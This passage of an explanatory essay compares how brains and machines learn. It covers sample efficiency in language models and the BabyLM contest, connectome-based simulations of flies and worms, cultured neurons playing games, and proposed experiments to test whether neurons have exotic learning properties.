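Training a network on a chip is harder than running a trained one, because training changes weights by very small amounts, while many analogue devices change in uneven jumps and wear out with use. Cannell notes that networks seem to need about 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well, but can often run with fewer.

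Loihi 2 has nevertheless shown a large advantage on one small learning task. Elvin Hajizada and colleagues had it learn to recognise household objects from a few examples each, as a robot might. It was about 70 times as fast as the best alternative running on a small graphics chip and used about 5,600 times less energy, with competitive accuracy. But a network trained beforehand had already converted the images into useful features, so Loihi 2 only had to learn which features went with which object. None of these systems learned to see or use language from scratch, which accounts for most of the cost of training.

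## Why do people learn from less data than machines?

By late 2026, AI systems on ordinary digital chips had solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In October, OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

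AI systems have also improved quickly at paid work. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced a test made up of real freelance projects in October 2025, the best system did 2.5% of them at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that one model did 41.3% of them to that standard.

These results show that machines can learn advanced mathematics and programming without neurons, although people may use some exotic property of neurons to learn such skills. The results don't show how much data the machines needed. People still seem to be much more sample-efficient than machines at many things, meaning that they need much less data to reach the same level of skill.

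### How large is the gap?

Children have adult-like grammar by about the age of five, when they have heard roughly 50 million words, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 language models on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is around 27 trillion words, or 540,000 times as many as a five-year-old has heard.

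However, Qwen3 also learned far more than a five-year-old knows, including programming and more than 100 languages. To compare sample efficiency, we would have to know how much data each learner needs for the same skill.

The child has also spent five years looking at things. In 2006, Kristin Koch and others estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. At 12 waking hours a day, a child has been awake for about 79 million seconds by the age of five, so each eye has sent about 100 terabytes.

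| Learner | Language | Visual input |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old | 50 million words, or about 0.3 gigabytes as text | about 100 terabytes from each eye |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion tokens, or about 144 terabytes | none in the text models |

The gap in data between people and machines nearly disappears when measured in bytes, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, and Sutskever told Patel that a five-year-old sees little variety because they spend most of their time at home. Text is less repetitive, and people write much of it to explain things.

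Children who are blind from birth learn to speak fluently, so vision also can't be the main reason children learn language from so few words. But blind children still have touch, hearing and other people to help them, so language alone may not be enough to learn from so few words.

### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how well models can learn from about as much language as a child hears. Its main English tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words. Since 2025, the contest has also limited models to about ten passes through the text. Children hear each sentence only once, although they may replay some of them in memory.

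A standard test of grammar, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50%. In the results Bazin and colleagues reviewed, the best scores were 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and 20 people score 96% when their judgements are combined.

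A model trained on about as many words as a child hears comes fairly close to a person on common grammar. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some small models did about as well on BLiMP, a test of grammar, as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on more than 10,000 times as much text.

The gap is wider for constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker must move the second "is" to the front, not the first. Children learn this, but the models Bazin and colleagues reviewed scored barely above chance on such questions after training on up to 50 million words. On a broader set of difficult constructions, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%.

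Linguists have long argued that children could not learn such rules from what they hear without innate constraints on grammar. Bazin and colleagues conclude that evidence from language models has neither refuted nor confirmed this argument. Many of these harder tests used fairly simple models, such as GPT-2, so the best BabyLM methods might do better.

Small models are much worse at understanding the world. One test measures whether they can tell if a sentence is more plausible in one context than another, and guessing would score 50. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the best of 55 entries in the 2026 contest's 100-million-word track scored 59.5.

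*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading entries in the 10-million-word track in September. These entries scored between 36 and 41 on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would score 37.5. They were also poor at tracking objects, such as a key that someone moves from a drawer to a box. An AI system that carried out the research itself produced the top entry, but that entry led the best one from another team by less than half a point overall.

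Children can learn about keys and drawers by handling them, so it makes sense that models learn little about such things from text alone. But adding pictures has not yet helped BabyLM models. No entry in the 2024 contest's text-and-image track beat the organisers' own models, and the only entry in 2025 also did worse than the organisers' models. The organisers supplied ready-made image features, which may have held the models back.

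Progress on the text tracks has been uneven. In 2025, the organisers retrained the previous year's winning model under the new limit on passes. The best retrained version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks in the 100-million-word track, compared with 58.4 for the best new entry.

Bazin and colleagues note that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same score on BLiMP, a test of grammar, whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Children may therefore be using something that transcripts leave out, such as who is speaking and what they are looking at.

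### Learning from one child's camera

A camera on a child's head records more of what the child learns from. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covers about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period.

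Their network learned to give similar internal codes to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different codes to frames and words from different moments. The researchers then gave it a word, such as "ball", and four images from the child's videos. It chose the right image 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images and captions from the internet, scored 67%.

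This test covered only 22 common words. The network did much worse with unfamiliar pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, getting about 35% right. A typical two-year-old can say a few hundred words and use them for objects in new places. But the two-year-old has had about 100 times as much experience as the network, so this experiment doesn't show how much better children are at learning words.

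In 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake reported training networks on vision alone, using 200 hours of video from one child's camera, without labels or strong built-in assumptions about objects. They found that the best networks did about 70% as well on average as a network trained on ImageNet.

In 2021, Orhan estimated that existing methods would need far more than a human lifetime of video to recognise objects as well as people do. A 2023 estimate by Orhan also took into account larger networks and sharper images, and found that about 20,000 hours of video, or 2.3 years, could be enough to match people on ImageNet. This is a large extrapolation, since the biggest experiment used 5,000 hours. If it is right, much of the apparent gap in vision came from networks that were too small and images that were too blurred.

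### Spending computation to save data

AI companies used to have little reason to use data efficiently, because they could always collect more text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computation used for training now grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3%. Researchers have therefore started to ask how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text if computation is unlimited.

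The simplest approach is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 result that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, but the gains fade quickly after that. With too many passes, the model overfits, meaning it learns accidental details of its training text and gets worse at predicting text it hasn't seen.

Kim and colleagues used two methods to reduce this problem on 200 million tokens of web text. They penalised large weights about 30 times as strongly as usual, which discourages a model from memorising. They also trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Separately trained models can learn different patterns from the same text, so together they use more of the information in it. The researchers estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as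 much text to match the best result their combined methods could reach with unlimited computation.

People have only one brain, but the result doesn't depend on keeping many models. Kim and colleagues trained a single model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with 100 million tokens, less text than a child hears by early adulthood. Their method has three parts:

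1. The size of the training steps repeatedly rises and falls. Large steps move the model towards a different solution, small steps let it settle there, and the researchers save a copy each time it settles.
2. Each new copy learns partly from the previous copy's predictions. These include the probabilities of words that did not appear but would also have made sense, which the text alone doesn't provide.
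3. The researchers use a small amount of separate text to decide how much weight to give each copy, then combine their predictions.

After 960 passes in total, the combined model predicted new text as well as a standard model would with 12.9 times as much data.

| Experiment | Text used | Data saved compared with a standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, web text | 200 million tokens | 5.17 times, by extrapolation |
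| Kim and colleagues, further training on mathematics | 4 billion tokens | 17.5 times |
| Mandal and colleagues, predicting text | 100 million tokens | 12.9 times |
| Mandal and colleagues, answering questions | 100 million tokens | 16 times |

These are large savings for about a year of work, but they probably can't grow forever by the same means. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on repeated or paraphrased text. They describe the results by the effective amount of data,

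D + η × D′,

where D is the amount of original text, D′ is the amount of repeated or paraphrased text, and η is how much each repeated token is worth compared with a new one. As D′ grows, η falls, so the total approaches a ceiling.

The ceiling on what a model can gain from repeated text is lower for larger models. With 20 tokens of original text per parameter, Qin and colleagues' formula implies that endless repetition is worth at most about 14 times the original text for a model with 30 million parameters, but only about 4 times for one with 600 million. The ceiling is higher when text is scarcer. These limits apply to repeating text while training a single model, and Mandal and colleagues designed their method to avoid them by training many different copies.

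### Does better AI mean learning from less?

AI systems also improve because researchers find better training methods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that these improvements divide the computation needed for a given level of ability by about six each year. Five years at that rate would divide it by almost 8,000. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

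But needing less computation isn't the same as needing less data. Training a standard language model takes roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

operations. A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²². A better method might halve this by using half the tokens, which also saves data. It might instead use half the parameters, which saves none. Companies often choose smaller models trained on more text because they are cheaper to run, so a model can become cheaper while its sample efficiency gets worse. The sixfold estimate therefore doesn't tell us how quickly sample efficiency is improving.

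Researchers have sometimes clearly saved both data and computation. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that nearly all the contest's gains from better algorithms came from using fewer operations. Much of this came from using less text. The original method used 10 billion tokens, and later record holders used fewer than 1 billion.

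GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 BabyLM contest, is another example. It learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. It scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, while GPT-2 scored 75% after 100 million. But GPT-BERT had other advantages. Part of its training text came from a larger AI model that had learned from far more data, and the 2024 rules didn't limit the number of passes over the training text.

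It is risky to infer anything about neurons from the present gap between people and machines. Better algorithms already let the same chips learn much more efficiently than they did a few years ago, and nobody knows how much more efficient they could become.

### What could explain the difference?

**Evolved priors.** Evolution may have built useful assumptions into the brain. If so, people's advantage should be largest in skills that mattered to their ancestors, and machines should need much less data if researchers give them similar assumptions. Michael Hu, Jackson Petty and others tested a version of the second prediction in 2025. They first trained a billion-parameter model on artificial languages with nested structures, like brackets inside brackets. The model then needed 33% less English text to reach the same performance, which is a small saving compared with the gap between people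 and machines.

Marblestone told Patel about a similar approach to vision, based on the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's work. The approach builds in the assumptions that objects have surfaces and that nearer surfaces hide farther ones. Such built-in assumptions could explain much of how children learn to see and perhaps to speak, but are less likely to explain how people learn recent skills such as mathematics and programming.

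If the brain learns efficiently mainly because of its innate reward signals, a machine with ordinary learning rules but richer training signals should need much less data. Many AI systems that learn by trial and error receive one score at the end of a task, even after thousands of steps. Sutskever told Patel that they could learn faster with a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece can learn from the mistake without finishing the game. He added that a machine could learn the same things without a value function, but more slowly.

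BabyLM has tried a different extra signal in one track, where larger models corrected or graded what small models wrote. Scores were generally lower than in the track where models learned from 100 million words of text alone. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since feedback from a larger model is very different from innate signals such as pain or curiosity.

**Choosing one's own experience.** A child can test an idea instead of waiting for an example. Suppose a child wants to know how far a block can hang over the edge of a table before it falls, to within a thousandth of its length. The child could find the answer in about ten attempts by trying the middle of the remaining range each time. Someone who watched others place blocks at random would need to see about 1,000 placements.

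This explanation predicts that learners who act will need less data than learners who watch. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens that saw light only in a circular apparatus. In each pair, one kitten walked around the apparatus and the other rode in a basket that moved in the same way, so the two saw similar things. The walking kittens learned to guide their movements normally by sight, but the riding kittens did so only after a few days of moving freely.

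The explanation works less well for language, because babies have little control over what people say. Bazin and colleagues note that the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, rarely speak directly to young children. In BabyLM, ordering the text by difficulty by hand has not consistently helped. Methods that select training data based on the model's progress have had larger effects.

The brain may learn more from each example because it does more computation on it. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain's abilities, a brain would do about 8 × 10²² operations during a child's first five years of waking life. That is about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ for each word heard, though most of them would go towards seeing, moving and other tasks. A model that used 10²⁶ operations to learn from 36 trillion tokens would use about 3 × 10¹² per token, more than 500 times fewer than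 the brain's total per word.

If people need less data mainly because the brain uses more computation, spending more computation on the same text should close most of the gap. So far, doing this has cut the data needed by a factor of 5 to 17. Mandal and colleagues' largest experiment used about 10¹³ operations per token, which may be less than the brain uses. But the ceilings that Qin and colleagues found suggest that more computation won't be enough unless the learning method can make good use of it.

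People might learn from less data because they have a better learning algorithm, one that AI researchers haven't found. If so, people should have an advantage in evolutionarily new skills as well as old ones, and researchers should be able to match human learning on ordinary chips. This explanation fits the record of algorithmic progress and Sutskever's argument from mathematics and coding. However, it explains little until someone describes the algorithm, which might consist of the brain's reward signals and its ways of choosing experience.

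If neurons have a special property that makes them learn efficiently, machines should still need more data than people after researchers have matched the brain's priors, training signals, experience and available computation. Nobody has come close to matching all of these, so the present gap is not much evidence for such a property.

An exotic property of neurons could save data only by supplying extra computation, so the brain would also need a learning method that uses that computation to learn from less data. The experiments so far, run on ordinary chips, show that learning methods can do this to some extent.

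### Do models still generalise worse than people?

In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and solves every available problem, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expected the second student to have the better career, and said that models were like the first, but more so. He also described models that introduced a second bug while fixing the first, then brought back the first when asked to fix the second.

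Part of this judgement is now out of date. The proofs of 2026 show that models can go well beyond their training data, at least in mathematics, because a model can't solve a famous open problem by remembering the answer. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 choose and interpret experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task.

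Trained models can also learn some new things from little data. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. This is arguably a fairer comparison than BabyLM for adult learning, because an adult learning a new language also already knows a great deal.

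Sutskever still seems right about how much data and practice it takes to produce such a model. No BabyLM entry has learned both grammar and ordinary facts about the world as well as a child does from a similar number of words. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. We would expect this gap if models still need far more practice than people, because a computer can generate and grade millions of mathematics problems but can't easily grade millions of attempts at managing a team.

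## Which experiments would tell the hypotheses apart?

An experiment can separate two hypotheses only if they predict different results.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result that would count heavily against it |
|---|---|---|
| The brain uses a general method that ordinary hardware can run | Areas of cortex for vision, language and planning change their synapses by the same rules, and a program that follows those rules learns new skills from as little data as a person | Those areas learn by fundamentally different rules |
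| The brain uses many specialised mechanisms | Blocking one mechanism removes one kind of learning and spares the others | One set of rules, given different inputs and rewards, reproduces learning in every area |
| Neurons are complicated, but chips can imitate them | Simulations with very simple neurons fail at some tasks, and adding known biology fixes them | Very simple neurons are enough for everything an animal learns, or detailed digital neurons never are |
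| Learning needs exotic physics | Learning stops when experimenters block the exotic process, even if ordinary signalling continues | A digital copy without that process learns as well and as quickly as the animal |

A general method could run on any of these kinds of neuron, so more than one row can be true.

AI's successes can't show which hypothesis is right, because a machine may acquire a skill in a different way than the brain does. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, but we can't learn how people multiply by studying it.

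AI's failures are even weaker evidence. Programs were poor at recognising objects until about 2012, when deep networks on ordinary chips began to improve quickly. The earlier programs had lacked data, computing power and better methods.

### Fly brains made of simple neurons

A wiring diagram, or connectome, lists which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. If behaviour depends on complicated processes inside neurons, a simulation with real wiring but very simple neurons should fail to reproduce that behaviour.

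In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) tried this with 127,400 neurons from a fruit fly's brain. The simulated neurons follow the leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest, and all have the same settings. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, the only number the researchers had to adjust.

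In simulations of a fly's brain, activating the neurons that sense sugar sent a signal to the motor neuron that lifts the feeding tube. This happened in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled ones.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its feeding tube, and 10 of them did. It had predicted no effect for the other 95, but 4 of those also made the fly extend its feeding tube. So 95% of the predictions were correct, but predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87%. Of all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% were correct, or 84% without this experiment. Surprisingly, the model correctly predicted that a group of taste neurons thought to attract flies would suppress feeding.

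Two simplifications in the model could explain its errors. Its simulated neurons are silent until something activates them, so it can't show what happens when one neuron quiets another that is normally active. It also leaves out neuropeptides, chemical messengers that can act on cells beyond the synapse.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modeled 64 types of cell involved in seeing motion, using a network of 45,669 simple neurons with the fly's wiring. They didn't know how quickly each type responds or how strong its synapses are, so they used backpropagation to find values for these 734 unknowns that let the network detect motion in videos.

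The network was built without recordings of neural activity, yet its responses agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. It correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to increases or decreases in light, and which cells respond to the direction of motion. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, the network still predicted the responses to light correctly but predicted direction poorly. Wiring therefore provides much of the information needed to predict how cells respond, but not all of it.

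Both models are evidence that simple neurons are enough for some of what a fly's brain does. But feeding reflexes and motion detection are largely innate, and neither model's synapses change with experience.

### A worm that resisted simulation

Biologists published the wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986. Yet *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, a 2019 review, notes that the wiring could not predict how the whole nervous system produces behaviour.

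Later work found reasons for this that don't require neurons to do anything mysterious. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, researchers activated neurons one at a time and measured which others responded. Signals did not spread as expected from the wiring, partly because neuropeptides drift to cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* maps this "wireless" network and reports that it is densely connected. Some of the worm's neurons also signal mainly with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes.

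A modern home computer can easily run a simulation of the worm, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), but researchers lack measurements of how each neuron turns its inputs into outputs. A 2023 proposal to obtain them would need thousands of hours of experiments. So the worm shows that a complete wiring diagram can leave out important signals, but it is poor evidence that neurons have exotic properties.

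### Simulated flies with bodies

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly walking to food, grooming itself and eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu and colleagues had reported that figure for their brain model, which had no body.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The brain model controls these programs through a few signals, such as "turn" and "groom", and the team chose by hand how strongly each signal acts. Visual input hardly affects what the fly does, and plasticity and learning are "largely missing".

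Realistic walking is weak evidence that a connectome model works like a fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton's team connected the wiring of a *C. elegans* worm to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the result walked like a fly. The trained network can evidently produce this walking whatever wiring it is connected to.

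The same problem affected many demonstrations that followed the release of a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the map in September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined videos of simulated flies playing computer games. The fly playing Beat Saber had been trained too heavily on one song and could not play others. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault found did not show a full loop from sensation to movement.

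A better test uses no training and compares real wiring with scrambled wiring. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated 172,433 simple neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, using the settings that Shiu and colleagues had published. The simulated fly had to walk around walls to reach sources of an odour.

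| Controller | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Scrambled wiring, with each neuron's number of connections unchanged | 18% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| Real wiring's leg commands replayed without the senses | 2% |

The wiring contributed less to these results than it might seem. A hand-written rule calculated which way the fly should turn from the difference in odour between its left and right. The network set how fast the legs moved and produced a number for how attractive the odour was. In a simpler arena, flies with scrambled wiring reached almost none of the three sources. When the researchers fixed the attractiveness number at about its normal value, the same flies reached 2.55 sources on average. So the experiment shows that the real wiring makes the odour attractive, but not that it computes how to reach the source.

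This model also failed to pass on a signal from the giant fibre, a large neuron that triggers escape in living flies by activating a motor neuron. The wiring diagram omits a direct electrical connection between the two cells, and the signal got through once the researchers added a connection to represent it.

### Simulated brains that learn

Eon's fly doesn't learn, but two simulated fly brains from late 2026 do, in a limited way. Both copy how flies learn to avoid an odour. Each odour activates a small set of Kenyon cells in a brain region called the mushroom body. If punishment comes with the odour, dopamine weakens the synapses from those cells to neurons that make the fly approach.

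Minnick and colleagues added this rule to their model. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the odour, and after training none did. But punishment without the odour had nearly the same effect, because about two-thirds of the Kenyon cells were active even without an odour. The researchers then reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value, which made the activity depend on the odour. After this change, the flies avoided the odour only if they had received it together with punishment.

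*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) simulated 139,248 neurons and let 18,674 connections change. After 30 pairings of an odour with punishment, the approach neurons' response to that odour fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second, while their responses to two other odours changed little. The trained model then learned to avoid a second odour 85.5% as strongly as an untrained model did, and kept 88% of what it had learned about the first.

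Asis also compared two learning rules over repeated cycles of learning and unlearning. A rule that could only weaken synapses worked once and then got stuck. The simulated fly unlearned and relearned in all four cycles with a rule that also strengthened a synapse if dopamine came before the odour. Experiments like this could help identify the rules real brains use, since a wrong rule may work at first and fail later.

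In both models, the researchers supplied the learning rule and the punishment signal. Asis also had to multiply the strength of one set of connections by eight and reverse the effect of 44 neurons. Without the reversal, every odour produced almost the same response. Some results depended on whether the model included very weak connections. When it did, for example, learning the second odour no longer did extra damage to the memory of the first. Reward learning wasn't possible because sugar did not activate the neurons that signal reward.

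*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) tests more broadly how much such choices matter. It compares real and shuffled wiring in a model of the mushroom body under 200 combinations of settings for properties that nobody has measured. In one comparison, the real wiring did better in about half of the 200 combinations, but in 88% of the 95 in which the model learned well. However, the model learned poorly with the settings that best matched measurements from flies. A researcher who adjusts a model until it learns could therefore get a misleading result about the wiring.

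Even with these limits, the models show that very simple neurons and a known rule can produce a basic form of associative learning, with no exotic process. But we can't tell from them whether the same is true of the cortex, where nobody knows the rules.

### Neurons that play games

If living neurons have a special ability to learn, they might show it outside the brain. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues, mostly at the company Cortical Labs, connected dishes of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simple version of the video game *Pong*. Electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that showed where the ball was, and activity in other parts of the dish moved the paddle. The cells received a brief, predictable stimulus after a hit and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss. The researchers expected the neurons to change their activity in ways that made their input more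 predictable.

In 20-minute sessions, rallies were longer on average in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. Cultures that received no feedback did not improve. But the rallies stayed short, usually a hit or two, and the cultures seemed to start from scratch in each new session. In 2023, a group of researchers objected in the same journal to the paper's claim that the cells showed "sentience". The small improvement could be real learning without being evidence of anything like a mind.

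In 2025, Moein Khajehnejad and others, several also from Cortical Labs, compared the cultures with three standard programs that learn by trial and error. Each program played about 70 rallies, roughly as many as a culture could play in 20 minutes. The cultures did better on several measures, even when the programs received the ball's position directly instead of an image.

This is weak evidence that neurons can do something chips can't, because the programs started with random weights and used methods designed for thousands or millions of attempts. A much simpler program that only had to find out whether to move the paddle towards the ball or away from it could learn the game in a few rallies. The most informative comparison would be with a simulation of simple neurons with ordinary changes at synapses, given the same stimulation as the living cells. If the simulation improved as quickly,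 those ordinary changes could explain the result.

Two demonstrations in 2026 used harder tasks, but both relied on programs that also learned. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, used organoids, small balls of lab-grown brain tissue, to balance a pole on a simulated cart. A program learned which neurons to stimulate after poor attempts. With this training, mouse organoids reached the researchers' standard in 46% of training cycles, compared with 4.5% when the stimulation was random, but they lost the improvement after 45 minutes of rest. Cortical Labs showed human neurons controlling a character in the shooting game *Doom*. Trainable software translated between the game and the cells, so it is hard to tell how much the cells themselves learned.

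Poor performance by cultured neurons wouldn't show that they lack special abilities either. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by Cortical Labs staff, notes that engineered cultures don't fully reproduce the brain's organisation into modules and levels. The cultures also have no innate reward system to signal what matters.

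### What the mouse cortex map shows

In April 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in it while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the neurons' activity with their connections.

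Neurons that respond to similar features were more likely to connect, even when they were in different layers and areas. This remained true after the researchers accounted for how often the cells' fibres passed close enough to form a synapse. An old theory of learning, often summarised as "cells that fire together wire together", predicts this pattern.

But other learning rules would produce this pattern too. The researchers found a similar one in artificial networks they had trained on a simple task with backpropagation. A map shows connections at one moment, and very different rules can lead to similar connections, so researchers need to watch synapses change to tell the rules apart.

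William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama studied synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a new movement in 2025. On the neurons' upper dendrites, synapses tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as their neighbours. On the lower dendrites, strengthening depended more on whether the synapse was active when the neuron fired. A single neuron therefore seems to use at least two learning rules. This counts against the simplest idea of a universal learning rule, but not against a general-purpose learning system, since neurons all over the cortex might use the same two rules. The result also fits the theory that separate parts of a neuron handle different signals during learning.

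Marblestone told Patel that wiring maps could still help by adding a "huge number of additional constraints" on theories of learning. For example, nobody knows whether the prefrontal cortex connects to auditory areas the same way it connects to visual ones. Similar wiring would support a common method, while large differences would favour specialised ones.

Maps of whole brains would show far more of this, but they are expensive. Marblestone cited an estimate of several billion dollars for the first complete map of a mouse brain. E11 Bio, an organisation that Marblestone's non-profit supports, hopes to reduce the cost to tens of millions. A human brain is about 1,000 times larger, so if mapping a mouse brain cost $20 million, mapping a human brain would cost about $20 billion.

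### Replacing a neuron with a chip

The most direct test of whether chips can do what neurons do is to swap one for the other in a living animal. It would have roughly these steps:

1. Find a neuron that an animal needs for learning a particular thing, and check that silencing it prevents that learning.
2. Record the neuron's inputs and outputs, and build a digital model of it that includes how its synapses change.
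3. Silence the neuron, send its inputs to the model and deliver the model's output to the cells it normally affects.
4. Teach the animal something new that depends on the neuron.

The first step rules out most neurons in the cortex, because an animal that loses one of them can still learn roughly as well as before. A fly would be a better choice, since a few of the mushroom body's outputs depend on just one cell on each side of the brain. But each of those cells receives signals from at least hundreds of others, and no existing device can read them all and respond in real time.

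Researchers have completed simpler versions. In 2000, Attila Szücs, Allen Selverston and colleagues connected an electronic neuron to cells from the circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach. The cells had lost their normal rhythm, and the electronic neuron restored it. In 2015, Roni Hogri, Matti Mintz and colleagues connected a chip to the brains of anaesthetised rats in place of the cerebellum's learning circuit. The chip used a simplified version of the cerebellum's learning rules. After the researchers paired a sound with a puff of air to the eye, the chip made the rats blink in response to the sound.

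The rat experiment is good evidence that a chip can take over one simple kind of learning. However, the chip did the job of a whole circuit in a much simpler way, without imitating any particular neuron. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the living circuit learns the same way, or whether a chip could replace neurons involved in more complicated learning.

If an animal learned normally after a chip replaced one of its neurons, that neuron could not have been contributing anything essential that the chip lacked. But the remaining neurons might still have special properties, and replacing just one might not disturb a process that they share. Experimenters would have to replace more and more neurons and see whether learning ever got worse.

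If the animal failed to learn, the model might be inaccurate, or the electrodes might have damaged the tissue or missed chemical signals. Experimenters could check the electrodes by keeping the neuron alive and sending its output to its targets through the same equipment. If the animal learned with this setup but not with the digital model, the model would be at fault. The exotic hypothesis would gain much support only if animals still failed to learn as the models became more accurate.

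### Blocking an exotic process

Researchers can test a proposal for a specific exotic process by stopping that process while leaving ordinary signalling intact. But most treatments, including drugs that affect microtubules, change both.

Differences between the effects of lithium isotopes could be due to mass instead of nuclear spin. Experimenters could separate these explanations by repeating a learning test with each isotope in magnetic fields of different strengths. A magnetic field can affect nuclear spins, but it doesn't change the mass of a nucleus. If the difference in learning between the isotopes changed with the strength of the field, spin would be the more likely cause.

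Another experiment could test Fisher's theory of entangled phosphorus nuclei by applying a magnetic field that varies from place to place. Such a field turns the two nuclei in an entangled pair by different amounts, whereas a uniform field turns both equally and leaves their relationship intact. MRI scanners can produce fields that vary, typically by up to about 40 millitesla per metre. The field at two phosphorus nuclei a centimetre apart would then differ by 0.4 millitesla, enough to make one turn about 7,000 more times per second than the other. That should quickly scramble their shared state without affecting ordinary spikes much.

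People already learn tasks inside MRI scanners, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning depends on entanglement between distant neurons. But the researchers who ran those scans were not testing this idea. A proper experiment would compare learning with and without variation in the magnetic field, and would confirm that the variation scrambled the spins.

If learning survived after experimenters blocked one exotic process, that would count only against that process. Someone could propose a different one, or suggest that the brain has a backup. If learning failed, the cause might be an ordinary side effect of the treatment, so experimenters would need to show that the neurons still fired normally and that blocking the process in several different ways had the same result.

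### An emulation that learns at an animal's own rate

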